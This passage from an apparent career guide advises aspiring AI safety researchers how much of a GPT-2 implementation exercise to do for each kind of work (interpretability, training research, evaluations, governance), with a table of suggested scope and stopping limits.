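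The first three together take about 18 hours and are a better start for anyone unsure whether they want to do interpretability. Those who are sure should still write the forward pass, because they will keep using what they learn from it.

### What to do for each kind of work

People who want to do research on training need the third part of the exercise most. They can use PyTorch's ready-made small layers and put the time saved into repeating runs with different seeds. *GPT Adventures* adds profiling and training across several graphics cards once the basic model works.

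For governance roles, hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research wanted policy knowledge and direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. MATS did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, but writing attention code seems unlikely to fill this gap in knowledge. An afternoon is enough to learn what tokens and weights are and how to estimate the computation in a training run.

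The limits below are for people who already know Python, and they should stop at the limit even if they haven't finished.

| Intended work | Forward pass | OpenAI's weights | Training | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Write all of it, with separate heads | Load them and match the logits | One short run, or none | When one patching experiment works on the copy, or after 40 hours |
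| Training research | Write it, using PyTorch's small layers | Load them once to check the code | Several seeds and one ablation | When the effect of the ablation is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, or after 60 hours |
| Evaluations | Read a short implementation | Run a ready-made GPT-2 and sample from it | Fine-tune an existing model if a project needs it | After one or two days, then build an evaluation |
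| Governance | Use an interactive demonstration | Skip | Work through one estimate of training cost | After an afternoon |
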